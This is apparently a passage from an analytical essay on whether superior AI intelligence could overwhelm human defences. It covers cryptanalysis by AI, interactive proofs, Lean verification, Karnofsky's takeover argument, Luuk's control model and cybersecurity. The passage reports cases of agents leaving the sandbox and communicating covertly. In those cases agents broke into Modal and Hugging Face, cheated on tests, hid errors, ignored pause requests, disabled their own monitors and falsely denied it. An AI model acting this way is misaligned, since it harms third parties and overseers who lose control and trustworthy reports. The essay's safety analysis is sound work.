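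The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of its appeal. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and nobody had put HAWK into use. In the same project, the model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES at least 200 times faster. That attack would still require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not work on full AES.

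A more serious announcement followed on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

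Outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are while the details are secret. British officials also confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat", according to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). But in the advisory that Tsai discusses, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. Switching to a new cipher protects only messages sent afterwards. Messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad don't have this problem, because no later discovery can reveal them.

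These findings fit the gap version of the superiority thesis. A more capable codebreaker found shortcuts that human experts had missed, and users had no warning that their barrier was weak, just as African rulers had no warning before quinine weakened theirs. The computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser is more hopeful. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) denies that cryptography is crumbling and argues that each discovered weakness helps designers build something stronger. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is reasonable. However, it assumes that defenders find the flaws first, as they did here, and a hostile AI that found them would presumably keep them secret.

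Defenders also need time to replace a broken cipher. According to AI Frontiers, NIST estimates that a new algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI systems found a new flaw every few years, people would always be relying on broken ciphers.

Cryptographers therefore recommend redundancy. In November 2026 Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on problems involving structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack is nowhere near practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards. But the group expects the attack to improve. It advises people to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery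 does not defeat them all, and to design systems that can quickly replace a broken scheme. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the ability to replace schemes quickly has become the main measure of readiness.

### Checking an answer from a stronger mind

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, which we call the checking asymmetry. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The attack on HAWK is also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the key. The attack on weakened AES is too slow to run, so it couldn't be tested this way. The model found it in a week, and two researchers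 then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

The asymmetry also helps attackers. AI Frontiers notes that companies can easily train models to break ciphers, because a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has worked.

Some claims can't be verified by checking a short answer. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend says that two balls, which look identical to you, are different colours. You can test this by holding the balls behind your back, tossing a coin to decide whether to swap them, then showing them again and asking whether you swapped. Your friend will always know if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A more intelligent friend would do no better, because the right answer depends on a coin toss that only you saw.

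This is an example of an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A checker with limited computing power puts random questions to a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. In 1990 Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, built on other researchers' work to show that a powerful prover can convince such a checker of the answer to any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is who would win a game like chess with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. An amateur could confirm a superhuman player's answer without understanding the strategy.

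A simpler case shows how this is possible. Take a puzzle with 100 switches, and suppose the prover claims to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings obey all the rules. The checker could never count them, but can do the following:

1. Write the rules as a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication, which equals 1 for every setting that obeys the rules and 0 for every other. The prover's claim is then about the sum of this polynomial over all the settings.
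2. Ask the prover for a short polynomial, *s*(*x*), that gives the sum over the other 99 switches when the first switch has the value *x*. Check that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the claimed total.
3. Pick a random number *r*, and ask the prover to justify the value of *s*(*r*) in the same way, using the second switch.
4. Continue until every switch has a random number in place of its 0 or 1. Then put those numbers into the original polynomial and check the last value without the prover's help.

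A prover who lied about the total has to send a false polynomial in the second step, because the true one would not add up. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a random *r* almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The last of these claims fails when the checker calculates the value directly. If there are *n* switches and the checker picks from *p* numbers, a lie survives with a probability of at most

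*n* × *d* / *p*.

With 100 switches, a degree of 10 and 10³⁸ numbers to pick from, a cheating prover's chance of success is at most 1 in 10³⁵. This guarantee holds however intelligent the prover is, as long as it cannot predict the random numbers. But an honest prover may need an impossible amount of computing power to compute the true answers, so Shamir's theorem doesn't mean that a real AI could prove every claim the theorem covers.

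### Proofs that a computer can check

A reader can check a written proof step by step without asking questions, but long proofs can be too much for people to check. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct. Hales then led a team that produced a *formal* proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, usually by computer because there are so many steps.

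Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a brilliant mathematician or a hostile AI. No one can talk it into making an exception, whereas Yudkowsky talked his way past human gatekeepers in his AI-box games.

AI systems can now write very long proofs for Lean. In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been working on a different version. Humans had already proved that theorem, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was new. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. Lean still confirmed that the argument was correct before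 the experts who knew the subject best could follow it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because even if errors were equally common in papers with and without code, there would be about a 17% chance that all three had none. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel checks every step of a proof, including every sign.

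In about 38 of 290 cases, however, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mathstodon. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result. Its later release, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described such manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise their review.

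### What a proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they think it means, and this is easy to get wrong. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because they don't include negatives. Someone who forgot this could state a theorem about bank balances that holds only because the numbers can't represent an overdrawn account. Similarly, a theorem might say that every system meeting certain conditions is safe. If no system could meet them all, the proof is valid but doesn't show that any real system is safe. An AI that wanted to mislead people would look for mistakes like these, since Lean would reject any invalid step in the proof.

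Reading the statement is still much less work than reading the proof. Szeider checked the Lean statement of the new result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper gives.

The kernel can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of one that could have let a false proof through. People can guard against such bugs by checking a proof with several independently written kernels, though Knight and Leveson found that independent programmers sometimes make the same mistakes.

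A proof about a computer system also depends on how well it describes the machine. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a formal proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018 other researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. The proof was still valid, but it did not cover that kind of leak.

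Most questions about AI safety are much harder to state as theorems. People can state precisely that a program never writes to a certain file, and they can refuse to run an AI's code until it comes with a proof of this. Proving that an AI will not harm anyone would require a definition of harm and a reliable mathematical description of the world, and nobody has either. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence has the same problem. They could not use Lean to check whether a new drug or a plan for the economy would work well or was a trap.

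## How an AI adversary differs from the strong parties of history

Where nobody can supply a proof, people have to rely on defences like those in the earlier cases, such as natural barriers, rival guards, inspections and threats. Apart from the chess and Go programs, the strong parties in those cases were groups of people. They thought at human speed, took years to train more soldiers, and mostly attacked from outside. A hostile AI more intelligent than its defenders might have none of these limits. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models showed how much that could matter, even though they were not trying to harm anyone.

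### A breakout during testing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing several models on 898 difficult computer-security puzzles. The models worked as agents, meaning they could act on a computer as well as answer questions. OpenAI meant most of them to work alone and offline, but during training in May, agents had found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. In early July, engineers repairing an overloaded system wiped out the agents' message board without realising its importance. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt it and were back online.

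Over the next few days the agents broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for help with their puzzles, mainly 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would require more. By 19 July they had full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

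The attack moved much faster than the response. The agents found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and had administrator access to several of its computer clusters two days later. OpenAI's alert came a week after that, and 68 days after the first message between agents. The Red Army, by comparison, took about six weeks to correct its mistakes in Finland. But human thinking speed explains only part of OpenAI's delay. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July repair did not know how significant this was.

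The agents also started inside the defenders' own systems, with computers and a connection to OpenAI's internal network, whereas Cortés had to cross an ocean. The agents' position was closer to that of Niger's presidential guard, which could seize the president because it was already in the palace.

### Concealment and careless defenders

A hostile AI might hide its aims until it was ready to act. The July agents are weak evidence that current models could hide their aims for long, because they hid very little. They wrote out their reasoning in readable text and sent so much traffic that a server failed. But they do show that defenders can overlook agents that are barely hiding.

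Other incidents support this. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June but came to light months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to communicate for about two months. Outside investigators then found ten more websites that agents had used in the same way (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

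The six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September included models hiding errors, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these lists without knowing how many agents ran without incident and how many incidents remain undiscovered.

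Investigators could reconstruct the July events largely because the agents had written down their reasoning. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to leave out or disguise such notes.

### Winning by numbers

A child takes about twenty years to become a soldier, but a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs no more intelligent than people could therefore win by numbers alone.

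Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computation needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

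At 5–10% of the workforce, the AIs would start out outnumbered, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky expects them to behave well at first, while companies made more of them for profit and gave them control of businesses, robots and weapons. They would also look for human allies who could provide computers safe from shutdown. Karnofsky compares them to a population that holds off revolting until it has a chance to win together.

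If this is right, the danger is greater than the superiority thesis implies, since people could lose to AIs that were only their equals. But Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and he leaves the reasons for another post.

The assumption about cooperation matters a great deal for the parity version of the thesis. Suppose the defenders' total intelligence, *D*, is 100, of which 60 comes from AI systems, and the attackers' total, *A*, is 10. If the defenders' AI systems all change sides, *D* falls to 40 and *A* rises to 70. Karnofsky therefore doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would protect anyone from AIs willing to work together.

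The July agents provide some evidence on this. They had separate tasks, yet they divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. But they got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They cooperated well enough to break into another company, but a takeover would require far more.

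### A gap that may keep growing

Human opponents stayed about as intelligent as each other, and the Mapuche had decades to catch up with Spanish cavalry. People may have much less time to adapt to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) said in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then can handle much longer tasks.

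Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's strength relative to its defenders tripled every year. A hundredfold head start would last about four years, and a ten-thousandfold one about eight. The length of a programming task is a poor measure of power, and Bengio and colleagues think progress could slow down. But defenders facing steady growth like this would need to keep strengthening their defences, because even an enormous fixed advantage would run out fairly soon.

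### What defenders have this time

Developers have advantages over their AI that Finland never had over the Red Army. They build the system, decide what it can access, own the computers it runs on and can test it repeatedly.

After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for it and delayed its most advanced training runs. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. OpenAI didn't have to outthink the models to take these steps. It could take them partly because the agents had not left its network, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026).

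All four advantages tend to shrink as companies put AI to use:

- **Control over access** probably goes first. An agent that can't read email, spend money or change software is less useful, so customers give it permission to do those things.
- **Ownership of the hardware** lasts longer, but switching it off costs more once hospitals and banks depend on it. It also gives a developer no control over copies running elsewhere. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon, and no single company could lock those away.
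- **Control over how AI is built** weakens when AI does part of the building. Forlini describes a case in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. The AI system grading its work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In October another AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.
- **Repeated testing** becomes less reliable when models recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

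Testing can also miss rare misbehavior, even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Developers can run a saved model thousands of times. If it behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about three in every 10,000 similar tasks. But if customers give it 100 million such tasks a day, it could still misbehave up to about 30,000 times a day.

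### Luuk's case for limiting control

How much would superior intelligence help an AI whose access was limited? Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, examines this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). The paper expresses an agent's effect on the world as

*I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*.

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the agent is allowed and able to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but control of only 0.1 gets a total of 0.3. A dictator with intelligence of 0.1, knowledge of 0.5 and full control gets 1.55.

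Luuk presents this formula as a way to keep track of the factors rather than as a measured law. The formula can't show that control matters most, because it assumes so by putting *C* in every term. An agent may also use *I* to gain more *C*, for example by talking someone into giving it a password. Luuk deals with this separately, in a list of conditions for a sudden catastrophe. A superintelligence would need to have or quickly gain the necessary knowledge, turn it into control within days or weeks, and then misuse that control. Defenders can prevent such a catastrophe by blocking or slowing any one of these steps.

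To estimate how much intelligence speeds things up, Luuk simulated agents searching for useful discoveries among many useless ideas. Testing an idea takes the same time for every agent, and some ideas can be tested only after earlier discoveries. Intelligence, written *β*, is the chance that an agent picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. If a share *r* of the ideas is useful, the chance that the next test succeeds is

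*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*.

An agent with intelligence *β*₁ therefore makes discoveries faster than one with intelligence *β*₂ by a factor of

[*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁) × *r*] / [*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂) × *r*].

Luuk gives a regular agent a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a *β* of 0.9. If half the ideas are useful, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing also works well. It is 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is useful, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. The factor never exceeds 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, however rare useful ideas become.

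The simulation then adds ten mandatory authorisation steps, such as approval by several people, at the discoveries that make the most other discoveries possible. In the digital scenario, an ordinary test takes one unit of time and a test that needs authorisation takes 20. In the physical scenario, they take 100 and 500 units. The table shows the average time each agent needed to finish.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
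|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, because they waste so little time on anything else. This is true relative to the time each agent would otherwise take, but in the digital scenario the steps added about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and about 56 to the regular agent's. Even with the steps, the superintelligent agent finished well before the regular agent did without them.

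### What if an AI can skip the steps?

The simulated agents can postpone an authorisation step but never avoid it. A real AI might be able to. Suppose that the superintelligent agent escapes part of the delay in the digital scenario while the regular agent obeys every rule. A rough estimate is to reduce the extra 41 units in proportion:

| Share of the delay avoided | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
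|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Half | 31 | 4.7 times |
| 90% | 14.6 | 10 times |
| All | 10.5 | 13.9 times |

Requiring authorisation could be worse than not requiring it if a hostile AI can evade the requirement while the defenders still have to wait. If the AI avoids the whole delay, its lead over the defenders is larger than it would be with no safeguards.

AI agents have already evaded or removed software safeguards. The July agents got around OpenAI's repairs almost immediately. In October the company disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it, and that one then falsely denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents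 disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Those agents could edit the safeguards as part of their work, but they could not have edited a lock that needs two people with physical keys, which is the kind of safeguard Luuk recommends. Luuk accepts that control would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit in time, but replies that the AI would have to discover the flaw, have enough access to use it and act before anyone responded, and that people can make each of these harder. This is a good reply because whether a bypass exists depends on the system. A two-key lock could still fail, though, if both keyholders relied on the same AI for advice and it deceived them.

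The model also treats intelligence as only the ability to choose well from a fixed list of ideas. Its superintelligence cannot think of ideas outside the list, test many at once or invent a faster test. Luuk answers that tests often have to happen one after another, and that a new instrument needs testing too. But Luuk concedes that a better instrument could make all later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. If an AI could speed up its tests, the ceiling would no longer apply.

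The ceiling of 9 also depends on giving the regular agent a *β* of 0.1, and nobody knows where people would fall on this scale. Against the simulation's less capable agent, which has a *β* of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the superintelligence was 54.5 times as fast in the digital scenario without authorisation.

Having to run physical experiments can slow even a perfect reasoner, and of the model's results, this one depends least on these numbers. The model gives no reason to expect the same protection where an AI can test its ideas on a computer. It also has no defender who notices an attack and responds, so the simulated delay would help in practice only if people used the extra time.

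### Slow defenders in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a fair present-day test of slow defenders, because attackers can try out ideas at digital speed while defenders often take weeks to respond. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a theory by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who works hard enough may find nearly all of them.

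Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender has missed is

1 − (1 − *p* × (1 − *p*))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | more than 99.9% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
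| 99.9% | 9.5% |

If AI raised the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 99.9%, the defender would be much safer. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. If the defender left a tenth of its fixes uninstalled, the attacker would again be almost certain to have a way in. Murphy and Stone think most organisations are in this position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Many got away with this because skilled attackers were scarce, but AI is making attackers much cheaper.

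Defenders can keep up better if they use AI too. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran the 23 attack-and-defence matches described at the start. The defending agents had full control of their own machine, while the attackers knew only its network address. Even so, the defenders fixed a flaw without disrupting the service in only 23.9% of cases, and did so while keeping every attacker out in only 15.2%. Attackers got in 28.3% of the time, so in many of the other failures the defender fixed nothing and the attacker didn't get in either. The matches lasted 15 minutes and used a model that is now well out of date, so they are weak evidence about today's balance between attack and defence.

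OpenAI's experience in July is more recent and probably more worrying. OpenAI has far more expertise than most companies and had deliberately tested its agents with reduced safeguards, but it still took more than two months to understand what they were doing. It has since extended monitoring to all its training and testing, and says safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. In practice that means using AI to watch AI, which brings back the problem of whether the guards are loyal and fail independently. The company has also blocked its models from the live internet during training and tests. Such a block doesn't need to be sophisticated or fast, but it does need to hold, and the July agents had got past earlier restrictions meant to keep them offline.
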